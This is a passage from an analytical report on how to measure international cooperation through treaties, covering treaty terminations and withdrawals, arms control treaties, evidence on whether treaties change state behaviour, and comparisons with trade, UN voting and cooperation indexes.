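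Koremenos argues that states may refuse to commit themselves at all if they expect circumstances to change, and that limits on a treaty's duration insure them against such changes. If escape clauses work in the same way, states that accept a strict treaty with one might otherwise have accepted only a weaker treaty, or none. Discounting every treaty with an escape clause by a fixed amount would therefore wrongly treat all such clauses as evidence of weak commitment.

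### Investment treaties that ended

Investment treaties show how much departures can matter, because UNCTAD records terminations as well as signatures.

IISD's *IIA Issues Note* (2018) reports that terminations outnumbered new investment treaties for the first time in 2017. That year also had the fewest new treaties since 1983. Third World Network (2018) reports 18 new treaties and 22 terminations, 17 of them by India. The table adds figures for 2019 from UNCTAD's *The Changing IIA Landscape*, for 2020 from UNCTAD (2021), and for 2024 and 2025 from the two recent UNCTAD reports. For 2022, the number of terminations comes from UNCTAD and the number of new treaties from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

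| Year | New treaties | Terminations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 18 | 22 | −4 |
| 2019 | 22 | 34 | −12 |
| 2020 | 21 | 42 | −21 |
| 2022 | 15 | 58 | −43 |
| 2024 | 30 | 4 | +26 |
| 2025 | 44 | 9 | +35 |

Investment treaties are therefore no longer ending faster than governments sign new ones. The number of new treaties returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2025, and governments signed at least 16 more in the first two months of 2026. Signings are still far below their earlier peak. Governments signed 689 investment treaties from 2001 to 2005, about 138 a year, compared with 154 from 2021 to 2025, about 31 a year.

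Much of that fall came from stand-alone bilateral investment treaties, which dropped from 594 to 82, while broader economic agreements that cover investment fell only from 95 to 72. One broad agreement can also replace many bilateral ones. Three regional agreements signed in 2024 created treaty relationships among 47 countries.

Governments also ended treaties for different reasons. The peak in terminations from 2020 to 2022 came mostly from European Union members agreeing to end their investment treaties with each other. They remained bound by EU law, so it would be odd to call this a retreat from cooperation. India's terminations are better evidence of dissatisfaction. Overall, governments replaced only 11% of the treaties they ended in the last decade.

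A terminated treaty may also remain partly in effect. Many investment treaties have a sunset clause, which protects existing investments for up to 25 years after the treaty ends. When both governments have agreed to end a treaty, they have usually cancelled this clause too. A government that leaves on its own generally can't cancel it, so subtracting the treaty from the count immediately would understate the government's remaining obligations.

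UNCTAD counted 2,625 investment treaties in force at the end of 2024. Adding the 34 that entered into force in 2025 and subtracting the nine that ended gives 2,650, but UNCTAD reports 2,661. The likely reason is that it keeps revising the database, which relies mainly on information that governments volunteer, according to UNCTAD's *International investment agreements database update* (2026). The difference of 11 treaties is small relative to the total, but larger than the number of terminations in 2025.

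### Leaving the landmine ban and the climate convention

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines had 165 parties in May 2025, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2025). Later that year, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were withdrawing because of the threat from Russia. Withdrawals take effect six months after notice, so the last became final in early 2026.

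Five departures reduce the membership by only 3%. But of the six European NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway stayed. The countries that left were among those with the strongest reasons to want landmines, so the 3% figure greatly understates the loss.

Ukraine's position is harder to classify. The landmine treaty doesn't let a country at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends. In 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text doesn't provide for suspension. A register that records only completed withdrawals still lists Ukraine as a full member.

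The cluster munitions ban lost its first member in March 2025, when Lithuania's withdrawal took effect.

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them connected to the UN. Counting all 66 would overstate the number of treaty withdrawals, because a state can leave most of these organisations without leaving a treaty. For example, it can stop funding or attending the UN's agency for women or its panel of climate scientists.

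The most important treaty on the list is the UN climate convention of 1992, which has almost 200 parties. The United States emits roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so its exit would reduce membership by about half a percent and the share of emissions covered by about 12 percentage points. Withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice.

Earlier American exits need similar care. Armitage lists several from President Trump's first term, including those from the treaty with Russia on intermediate-range nuclear forces and the Arms Trade Treaty. The nuclear forces treaty had bound the United States for three decades, but the Arms Trade Treaty never had, because the United States signed it without ratifying it. Subtracting both from the number of treaties in force would therefore record the loss of an obligation that never existed.

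States have long left treaties, so the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 can't by themselves show that departures have become more common. They would have to be compared with a normal rate, and none seems to be available for treaties in general. For alliances, Armitage reports that the average one between 1816 and 1989 lasted less than ten years, and that a quarter of bilateral alliances ended in renegotiation.

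### New START and a ranking of five arms treaties

Some treaties end without anyone withdrawing. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It took effect in 2011, allowed only one extension, and expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The expiry would not appear in a tally of withdrawals or in a count of new treaties, which would include only the signing in 2010.

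Comparing New START with four other arms treaties shows how much the ranking depends on the measure. For the nuclear treaties, the last column uses estimates from the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces, 2026* (2026), which puts the world total at 12,187 warheads. Kristensen and Korda give the same total in *World nuclear forces* (2026), but they also work on the federation's estimates, so this isn't independent confirmation. The cluster munitions figure comes from Kravik's estimate of who held the stockpile during the negotiations.

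| Treaty | Raw count | Members (rank) | Members' share of the weapons (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 | about 190 (1) | 96% (1) |
| Nuclear test ban | 1 | 178 (2) | 5% (4) |
| Cluster munitions ban | 1 | about 110 (3) | at most about 10% (3) |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 1 | over 70 (4) | 0% (5) |
| New START, before it expired | 1 | 2 (5) | 86% (2) |

All five treaties are equal in a raw count. New START ranks last by membership but second by share of the world's warheads, because its two members own 10,462 of them. The test ban, which has never entered into force, has 178 ratifications, but France and Britain are the only nuclear-armed states whose ratifications still stand. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, which reduced the number of ratifications by one and the share of warheads from 49% to 5%.

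Warhead share is only a proxy measure for a treaty about testing. Counting past tests instead would give different percentages but would not raise the treaty's ranking by much, because the United States and Russia carried out most of the world's nuclear tests.

The choice of register also affects the comparison, because a count of treaties deposited with the UN includes the three with the lowest coverage but omits the two with the highest, the NPT and New START.

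Ranking the treaties by depth, or how tightly each restricted existing arsenals, would change the order again. The NPT covers 96% of warheads in the sense that their owners are members, but it lets the five largest nuclear powers keep their weapons. It obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no limit or deadline. New START set a numerical limit and provided for inspections to verify it, so it would have ranked first until it expired in 2026. Its expiry reduced a count of tens of thousands of treaties by one, but it removed the only binding cap on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

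## Testing whether treaties change behaviour

A treaty can cover most of an activity, set a strict limit and have members who all obey it without changing their behaviour. New START's cap of 1,550 warheads, for example, reduced deployments only if Russia or the United States would otherwise have deployed more. To test a treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate what its members would have done without it.

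### Full compliance and no effect

Suppose a treaty limits each member to 50 units of a pollutant a year, and countries A, B, C and D join. The table uses invented numbers to compare this treaty with a stricter one that has the same members and a limit of 30 units.

| Country | Emissions without a treaty | With a limit of 50 | With a limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 30 |
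| C | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| **Total** | **165** | **165** | **130** |
| **Members complying** | – | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

With a limit of 50, every member complies but emissions stay the same, because all four countries were already within the limit. With a limit of 30, emissions fall by 21%, even though D breaks the treaty and compliance drops to 75%.

Suppose two other countries emit 80 and 100 units and refuse to join the looser treaty. Non-members then emit 90 units on average and members about 41. A researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that the treaty cut emissions by about 49 units per country, when it had no effect. This is called the selection effect, and it arises because the states that join a treaty are often those that would have complied with its terms anyway.

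Comparing each country with its own past removes permanent differences between members and non-members. Researchers can also subtract the change among non-members from the change among members, a method called difference-in-differences. If members cut their emissions from 60 to 50 while non-members went from 100 to 95, the estimated effect of the treaty is a cut of 5. This estimate is correct only if members would have cut by 5 without the treaty. If a country joined because voters had just elected a greener government, the estimate may include cuts that resulted from the election rather than the treaty.

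Researchers cannot randomly assign treaties to countries, which makes it hard to isolate a treaty's effect on behaviour. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* calls this perhaps the hardest obstacle in a field where scholars still disagreed after more than a decade of empirical work. For example, Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that one study of the UN Convention against Torture found signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that the treaty made torture more likely.

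Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author of the largest review of treaty effects, suggests in York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. If governments that expect to become more repressive are especially keen to sign, signatories' human rights records will worsen even if the treaty does no harm.

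### The debate over compliance

In *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaty promises most of the time. States negotiate the texts themselves, so the rules usually suit them, and reconsidering every obligation whenever it came up would take a lot of effort. The Chayeses attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or staff, or changes that take longer than expected, and few to a decision to cheat. Sanctions are expensive and rarely used, so they recommended clearer rules, regular reporting and technical help.

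George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance was high, but often because treaties demanded little. High compliance with shallow treaties is poor evidence that states would keep to deep ones without enforcement, because states usually have a stronger incentive to cheat on deeper treaties.

To see why, suppose two countries each restrain themselves by an amount d. Each country's restraint gives the other a benefit of 6d and itself a loss of d². The loss rises faster than the benefit because countries make the easiest cuts first.

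| Depth (d) | Each side's gain if both comply | What a country saves by cheating | Chance of another round needed to prevent cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 1/2 |

As in the arms-limit example, the last column assumes that a single breach ends the arrangement for good. At a depth of 3, complying earns 9 in every round, while cheating earns 18 once and nothing afterwards, so deterring cheating requires at least an even chance of another round. Tripling the depth less than doubles the gain from cooperation, but it makes the penalty needed to deter cheating nine times as large.

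Koremenos found that only about a quarter of agreements gave the parties a reason to cheat, which supports part of this argument. If that share is typical, overall compliance would be high even if states often broke the agreements they had a reason to cheat on.

The Chayeses are still right that some breaches have nothing to do with the temptation to cheat. A government with a handful of labour inspectors can't end child labour by ratifying a convention, and fining it would leave less money for inspectors. The practical disagreement is about what mainly causes breaches of demanding treaties. Aid should work better than penalties if governments lack the capacity to comply, but aid alone won't remove the incentive to cheat if that is the main cause. Compliance rates can't show which cause matters more, because they don't measure how much governments changed their behaviour.

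### What 82 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined the available measurements of treaties' effects. In a ten-year project, they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records for quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. They found 224, but only 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine. Those 82 provided 199 separate estimates of the effects of 53 treaties.

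The table shows how the treaties were distributed, using counts from CTV News and Down To Earth. Here, a treaty has an enforcement mechanism if a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific sanction, such as a financial penalty or expulsion.

| Field | Treaties | With an enforcement mechanism | Consistent intended effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | yes |
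| Environment | 5 | 2 | no |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | no |

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's predecessor, had some of the best results. It was even associated with less child labour, according to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. It was associated with worse human rights practices, more child labour and no improvement in health.

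The researchers also tested four features that are meant to hold governments to account. Transparency mechanisms make governments share information, oversight mechanisms monitor them, complaint mechanisms hear grievances and enforcement mechanisms punish breaches. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was linked to better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it, as Poirier told an interviewer in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

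Reporting and monitoring are close to what the Chayeses recommended, so this finding seems to support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. The trade result may also fit their theory, because a country that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to raise their own tariffs, and so may face a penalty even if the text doesn't provide for one. Human rights treaties have no equivalent, since governments can't sensibly retaliate against torture in another country by torturing their own citizens.

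Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also appeared to do better, and those negotiated through economic organisations did better than those negotiated through the UN. These findings are hard to separate from the difference between fields, because economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties.

The measured effect was largest at signing, much smaller at ratification, and absent when the treaty entered into force, according to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He and his colleagues infer that treaties work through the attention and social pressure surrounding negotiations, rather than through legal obligation.

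*Before ratification* offers another explanation. A government that wants its partner to ratify a treaty may change its policies early to win over influential groups in the partner country. Developing countries that signed trade agreements with richer ones tended to adopt car emission standards between signature and ratification. If a country cuts emissions from 100 to 90 after signing but before ratification, and keeps them there, a study that starts at ratification finds no effect, even if the prospect of a binding treaty caused the whole cut. Selection could produce the same pattern if governments sign treaties just as they adopt policies they had already chosen.

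### How far to trust the 2022 result

The review avoids some common weaknesses of its kind. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan the team published in advance, included the comparisons between policy fields and enforcement mechanisms, so the team didn't invent them after seeing the results. The researchers rated only two of the 82 studies at serious risk of bias.

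The enforcement finding is nevertheless fragile, because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had an enforcement mechanism. Both were environmental, and anything else they had in common, such as a cheap solution or a wealthy membership, could explain why they did better. Having several estimates for each treaty doesn't help much, because they all concern the same two agreements. The definition of enforcement also matters. The published plan mentioned "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement, and a definition that broad would have put more treaties in the enforcement group.

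Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. That conclusion is much too strong for evidence from two treaties, and the theoretical case for penalties is better than this statistical one.

Another limitation is the unit the researchers used. The 82 studies measured everything from trade flows to torture, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic:

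Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. A treaty that raises trade by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 points, gets a Z of 4. One that cuts deaths by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, gets a Z of 2. The first treaty scores higher because its effect is more certain, although the second's is far larger.

Comparing Z across fields may favour trade treaties, because researchers usually study trade between pairs of countries and human rights within single countries. A sample of 150 countries has 11,175 pairs, about 75 times as many observations. Z grows roughly with the square root of the sample size, so an equally strong effect could have a Z more than eight times as high in the trade data. The real advantage is smaller, because pairs that include the same country aren't independent, but some of the gap between fields could still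 come from the number of observations.

A result near zero also doesn't prove that a treaty had no effect. Suppose a treaty cuts an abuse by 10%, and a study estimates the cut at exactly 10% with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 26% cut to a 6% increase, so the effect would not be statistically significant. Pooling many such studies would reveal the effect if they all measured the same thing. The studies in this review covered very different treaties, so an average near zero could also come from a mix of treaties that worked and treaties that backfired.

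The data on human rights also have problems. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors have become stricter over time, which can lower a country's rating even if its conduct hasn't changed. After correcting for this, he found that countries that had ratified the torture convention treated people better. The negative results for human rights treaties may therefore partly reflect stricter monitoring.

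Finally, 53 treaties are a small and unusual sample. Poirier and Hoffman compare their sample with "over 250,000" treaties, the same inflated total as in the Hong Kong library's guide. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on Earth.Org, even describes the study as an analysis of 250,000 agreements. A more suitable comparison is the 6,009 multilateral treaties in the Global Treaty Database, of which 53 would be less than 1%. Researchers tend to evaluate famous treaties with measurable goals and are much less likely to study postal conventions or shared technical standards. The review also left out bilateral treaties.

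More recent work supports the result for trade. In *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and GATT. They report a positive and statistically significant effect on average, although the estimates differ widely in size and some are negative. Economists have written almost as many papers about this one trade institution as Hoffman and his team could use for all 53 treaties. If it takes that many papers to establish an average effect for the WTO, one or two studies of a human rights treaty can't establish much.

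### Did the tobacco treaty reduce smoking?

One of the more careful evaluations of a single treaty concerns the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. States adopted it in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005. It promotes policies such as higher tobacco taxes, smoke-free public places, warning labels and advertising bans. By 2019 it had 181 parties but no enforcement mechanism.

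*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) tested whether cigarette consumption fell faster after the treaty. They used national figures for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015, covering over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. An older dataset was unsuitable because its compilers had smoothed the figures, which would have hidden any sudden change.

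The researchers had no ordinary comparison group because almost every country had joined the treaty, and it could affect non-members too, for instance by changing attitudes or prompting tobacco companies to move their marketing. So they used two methods to estimate what would have happened without the treaty.

The simpler method, interrupted time series analysis, extends the trend from before 2003 and checks whether the later figures depart from it. Because consumption had risen and then fallen, the researchers analysed the change from one year to the next:

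change in year t = a + b × t + L × (1 after 2003, otherwise 0) + S × (years since 2003)

Here, a is the starting value and b is the trend before the treaty. L measures any sudden shift after 2003, and S measures any change in the trend. If the treaty worked, L or S should be negative. These are the worldwide results, in cigarettes per adult:

| Term | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
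| b, earlier trend | −1.67 | −2.53 to −0.82 |
| L, sudden shift | +24.06 | −0.95 to +49.08 |
| S, change in trend | +1.73 | −3.18 to +6.65 |

Both L and S are positive, the opposite of what the treaty's supporters would hope for, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With a starting value of 22.48, the equation implies that consumption peaked in the mid-1980s and that by 2003 it was falling by just over 30 cigarettes per adult each year. The estimated shift would have slowed that fall to around 8 a year.

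This method sets a demanding standard. The annual decline had been growing by 1.67 cigarettes each year, and the comparison assumes that it would have kept growing. By 2015 consumption would have had to fall by more than 50 cigarettes per adult in a single year to match the forecast. Even if the treaty had kept consumption falling by 30 cigarettes a year when the decline would otherwise have slowed, the method would have recorded a failure.

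The other method avoids this assumption. The researchers used data from before 2003 to estimate how consumption varied with each country's economy, political system, tobacco industry and human development, then used the same factors to predict consumption after 2003. By 2008, adults were smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted. This was well within the margin of error, since only a gap of 364 or more would have fallen outside the 95% range.

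The threshold of 364 cigarettes a year is about one a day for every adult, including non-smokers. A treaty that prevented half a cigarette a day per adult would have been a major public health success, but this test would probably not have detected it. The study is therefore good evidence against a very large worldwide effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The worldwide average also combines very different trends. By 2013, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. In the simpler analysis, Europe was the only region where the decline accelerated significantly after 2003.

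Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have responded to stricter rules in rich countries by shifting their marketing to poorer ones. If so, the treaty may have helped some of its members and harmed others. But rising incomes also made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, and countries joining the European Union had to adopt strict tobacco rules regardless of the treaty. The researchers don't claim to have separated these causes. They also tested so many groups of countries that they could expect a few significant results by chance.

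The results barely changed when the starting point was moved to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the treaty became binding in each country. Forty-two further analyses also did not reveal a worldwide effect.

Earlier research had shown that the recommended policies reduce smoking when countries fully implement them. The likely problem is that many governments joined the treaty without fully implementing those policies. The treaty may also have benefits that don't show up as a break in the worldwide consumption trend. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how the convention was crucial to Uruguay's legal defence of its tobacco rules.

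Few studies in this field are quasi-experiments, which imitate an experiment without random assignment. When Hoffman and colleagues published theirs, a systematic review had found only one other among all quantitative evaluations of international law, and it was about bilateral tax treaties and foreign investment. Most of the evidence in the 2022 meta-analysis therefore probably rests on weaker comparisons.

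### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that worked. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required them to stop almost entirely. Nearly every country has joined. *Lessons for COP30* credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide.

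Unlike the tobacco convention, the protocol penalised countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members and later stop selling to them. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade restrictions changed countries' incentives, so that once enough had joined, the rest did better by joining too.

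Suppose that phasing out CFCs costs a country 4 units, and that staying out of the treaty costs it 0.1 units in lost trade for each member. With 20 members, staying out costs 2 units, so the country stays out. With 60 members, staying out costs 6, so it joins. The tipping point is 40 members, where the two costs are equal. Above that, the problem is more like agreeing on a postal format than limiting arms, because each country wants to do what the others are doing.

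The protocol also helped countries that lacked the means to comply. Developing countries had an extra ten years, and a fund paid for much of their transition. When Russia missed its deadline in the mid-1990s, the other members gave it financial help but also restricted its exports of the chemicals. Both sides of the compliance debate can therefore cite the protocol. The trade restrictions are what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would recommend, while the fund and the extra time follow the Chayeses' advice.

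But some of the 98% phase-out would have happened without the protocol. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made a phase-out cheaper. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s were largely voluntary, and that the protocol mostly recorded what they were already willing to do.

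This objection is convincing for the early cuts in rich countries but much less so for the later phase-out. Countries that had little to gain from acting alone also gave up the chemicals, with outside money and under a shared timetable. It seems unlikely that almost all of them would have done this in the same period without a treaty. The protocol probably caused much of the later phase-out, although there is no comparison group to show how much.

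The Montreal Protocol's success may not transfer easily to other problems. A few companies made CFCs, and the chemicals could be replaced without asking billions of people to change their habits. Scientists can also detect large breaches from air samples, which isn't possible for hidden warheads or secret AI training runs. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

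### What to multiply a treaty count by

The formula from the start of the report, effect = N × c × b × r, can now be made more concrete. For a treaty that limits a harmful activity, a rough estimate of the reduction is:

reduction = coverage × depth × delivery × (1 − leakage)

Depth here means the extra cut the treaty requires. Delivery is the share of that cut that members actually make, and leakage is the share of the resulting gain offset by increases elsewhere.

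Take a treaty whose members produce 80% of a pollutant and promise to cut it by 30%. If they would have cut it by 20% anyway, the depth is only 10 percentage points. Suppose they deliver 70% of this, and factories moving to other countries cancel out a quarter of the gain:

0.8 × 10% × 0.7 × 0.75 = 4.2%

The treaty itself would reduce pollution by about 4%, even though governments could truthfully announce that countries responsible for 80% of the pollution had agreed to cut theirs by 30%, which sounds like a 24% reduction. If the treaty had no depth, meaning it required nothing beyond what countries would have done anyway, it would not reduce pollution at all, however many countries joined and however faithfully they complied.

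Some researchers already make similar adjustments when they measure treaties. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* presents a model of environmental treaties that combines membership, budgets, enforcement and other features. It measures membership by the members' share of the world economy. The UN biodiversity convention scores only 0.714 out of 1 on membership because the United States hasn't joined, although nearly every other country has. The model estimates what a treaty could achieve if members fully implemented it, so researchers still have to measure separately what members actually do.

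Depth and delivery are the hardest terms to estimate, and outside trade and finance they have the weakest evidence. If typical treaties in other fields have as little effect as the 2022 meta-analysis suggests, signing fewer of them would have done little harm. But a few treaties may account for most of the benefit. The UN Treaty Series has 144 fewer multilateral treaties from the 2000s than from the 1990s, and the loss would be large if even one of the missing treaties had worked as well as the Montreal Protocol.

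## Comparing treaty counts with other measures of cooperation

Evaluations like those of the tobacco convention or the Montreal Protocol test one treaty at a time. To test whether the number of treaties is a good indicator of cooperation, researchers can check whether it moves with other signs of cooperation. If two countries are growing closer, they should sign more treaties, trade more and vote together more often at the UN. If treaty counts moved with neither trade nor UN voting, they would probably be measuring something other than cooperation.

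Indicators can also agree for reasons unrelated to cooperation. An index that includes treaty membership will resemble a count of treaty members because the two share data. And almost any two things that grew between 1950 and 1990, such as treaties and air travel, will look related. A good test uses separate data for each indicator and removes the common trend.

### Treaties and trade

The most thorough test of this kind compares treaties with trade. Broner and colleagues used a gravity model, the standard way to explain trade between pairs of countries, with yearly exports from 1830 to 2020 and almost 1.2 million observations. For each pair, they counted the treaties both countries had signed in the previous 20 years. In simplified form:

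log(expected exports) = β × log(treaties) + ties between the pair + exporter's year + importer's year

The ties are distance, a shared language, a shared border and a colonial relationship. The two country-year terms account for anything that changes a country's trade with all its partners, such as a recession. β measures how much more a country trades with partners it has more treaties with.

The table shows how β changes as the test becomes stricter. The last column applies β to a country whose recent treaties with the United States increase from 26 to 47, roughly the difference between Ethiopia and Belgium in 2010.

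| Test | β | Extra trade |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model, 1830–2020 | 0.255 | 16% |
| Each pair compared with its own past, 1830–2020 | 0.102 | 6% |
| The same from 1988, allowing for trade agreements, WTO membership and tariffs | 0.060 | 4% |

The paper reports the first of these effects as 20.65% because it multiplies the 81% increase in treaties by 0.255. That shortcut is accurate only for small changes, and compounding gives 16%. The 6% figure is more informative because permanent reasons for two countries to be close don't inflate it. The further drop to 4% comes mostly from using a shorter period, since adding WTO membership and tariffs lowers β only from 0.067 to 0.060.

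The economists also checked whether treaties or trade came first. Treaties signed 10 to 20 years earlier had the strongest link with current trade, with a coefficient of 0.070, followed by those from the past ten years at 0.047. Treaties that a pair would sign in the next ten years had a coefficient of 0.019, which was not statistically significant. If trade led to treaties but treaties did nothing for trade, we would expect the opposite pattern. But the margins of error are too wide to clearly separate 0.047 from 0.019.

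Historically, treaty-making also grew before exports did. Between 1965 and 1975, developing countries more than doubled the number of treaties they signed each year with Western countries, while their exports to those countries stagnated. Those exports began to grow only in the mid-1970s.

This order still doesn't prove that treaties cause trade. When communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, new governments could sign treaties within months, but companies needed years to build factories and find customers, so treaties would have come first even if they had no effect on trade. Broner and colleagues describe the result as a correlation, and in their model treaties and trade encourage each other.

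The results by subject suggest that treaties are partly a sign of close relations between countries. Space treaties have a coefficient of 0.075, more than twice that of treaties on taxation (0.033) or lending (0.030). Very little trade depends on space law, so countries that sign space treaties together are probably close in other ways. With so many subjects, chance may explain some of these differences, but the pattern fits better with treaties reflecting alignment than with each one opening a market.

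Treaty patterns also seem to reflect blocs of countries. Two countries that both sign an unusually large share of their treaties with the United States trade about 5% more with each other, even after accounting for the treaties between them. When one partner is close to the United States by this measure and the other is distant, they trade about 5% less.

All of this evidence compares pairs of countries, so it supports using treaties to identify which countries are close to each other. Like the economists' regression on dominant powers, it can't show that a lower world total means less cooperation. World trade grew quickly from 2001 until the 2008 financial crisis, while the number of new treaties was already falling.

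### Voting at the United Nations

Votes in the UN General Assembly are a common alternative measure of alignment. The simplest version is the share of votes on which two countries vote the same way. The data begin in the 1940s and cover almost every country, so they include pairs of countries that have never signed a bilateral treaty.

Voting and treaty-making are only weakly related. During the Cold War, countries that voted more often with China and Russia also signed a larger share of their treaties with them. The equivalent relationship for the United States was not statistically significant. Military alliances are more closely related to treaty-making. After the Second World War, allies signed about twice as many treaties with each other as non-allies did.

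When the economists added voting agreement to their model, ten percentage points more agreement was associated with about 7% more trade, and the coefficient for treaties fell from about 0.10 to 0.08. Both measures were statistically significant, so they seem to capture partly different things.

The main problem with voting as a measure of worldwide cooperation is that agreement depends on what comes to a vote. When the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, about 75% of pairs of voting countries cast the same vote. When it decided in 2019 to begin negotiating a cybercrime treaty, only 37% of pairs did. The second question was more divisive, so the drop doesn't mean that international agreement had halved in six years.

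Some subjects also dominate the agenda. The political scientist Erik Voeten points out that more than a third of the votes in recent decades concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Rivals such as India and Pakistan often vote alike because they share views on global questions, despite their serious disputes with each other. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) reduce the agenda problem by using resolutions that return with the same wording to link one year's scores to the next. Changes in raw agreement are much harder to interpret than changes in these scores.

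### The Multilateralism Index

Broader indexes combine many indicators. The International Peace Institute and Institute for Economics and Peace's *Multilateralism Index 2024* (2024) compares 2013 with 2023 in five domains: peace and security, human rights, climate action, public health and trade. It scores each domain on three dimensions:

- participation: whether states join, use and fund multilateral bodies and agreements
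- performance: whether those bodies carry out their plans, and whether the problems they address are shrinking
- inclusivity: the involvement of groups outside government, and women's representation

Each of the 45 indicators is scored from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means the highest level possible or the highest since 2000, depending on the indicator. Domain and dimension scores are simple averages.

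Participation rose in every domain except trade, and inclusivity improved in all five. Performance fell most in peace and security, as the Security Council became deadlocked and violent conflict increased. It also fell significantly in human rights and climate action. Performance declined in "most" domains according to the summary and in every domain according to the introduction, so the weakest declines were probably small. Results for health and trade were mixed, according to the text.

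Rising participation is consistent with the fall in new treaties because the index measures membership of existing agreements, giving more weight to powerful members. If a country joins a disarmament treaty from the 1990s, the score rises although nobody has negotiated anything new.

Treaty membership and voluntary funding make up two-thirds of the participation indicators. Nearly all the growth in UN funding came from voluntary contributions, and donors increasingly dictate how the UN can spend them. Seven wealthy countries provided about two-thirds of multilateral development aid over the decade. The two institutes therefore caution against treating higher participation as a broad increase in commitment. Some states may be staying in multilateral bodies to fight over their direction.

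Performance has a different weakness as a measure of cooperation. It can fall even when cooperation is high, if problems grow faster than the response. In 2023, for example, donors provided the second-highest amount of humanitarian funding ever, but the gap between funding and needs was the largest on record.

### The Global Cooperation Barometer

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026), produced with the consultancy McKinsey, shows cooperation as more stable. It combines 41 metrics from 2012 to 2024 under five headings: trade and capital, innovation and technology, climate and natural capital, health, and peace and security. It sets each metric to 1 in 2020 and, where possible, adjusts for growth in population or the world economy. Under each heading, it averages actions, such as trade flows, with outcomes, such as life expectancy, and then weights the five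 headings equally.

The barometer excludes "on paper" commitments, so it is a more independent check on treaty counts than the Multilateralism Index. By its measure, overall cooperation was largely unchanged in 2024. Cooperation on innovation and technology rose by about 3%, and cooperation on climate also improved. Trade and health cooperation was roughly flat, while every peace and security metric was below its pre-pandemic level.

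Metrics tied to multilateral institutions fell most. Development aid dropped by 10.8% in 2024, and health aid, peacekeeping and multilateral resolutions were each more than 20% below their 2019 levels. But the peacekeeping and resolutions metrics are divided by the number of conflicts. If conflicts increase by 25% while the number of peacekeeping missions stays the same, the peacekeeping metric falls by 20%. Its decline may therefore partly reflect more conflicts rather than fewer missions.

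The average can also stay steady despite a serious loss. If the five headings start level, a 5% rise in each of four offsets a 20% fall in peace and security. Some of the measures could keep improving even if governments agreed on very little. International bandwidth, for example, is four times what it was in 2019, and the barometer counts cheaper lithium-ion batteries as progress in innovation.

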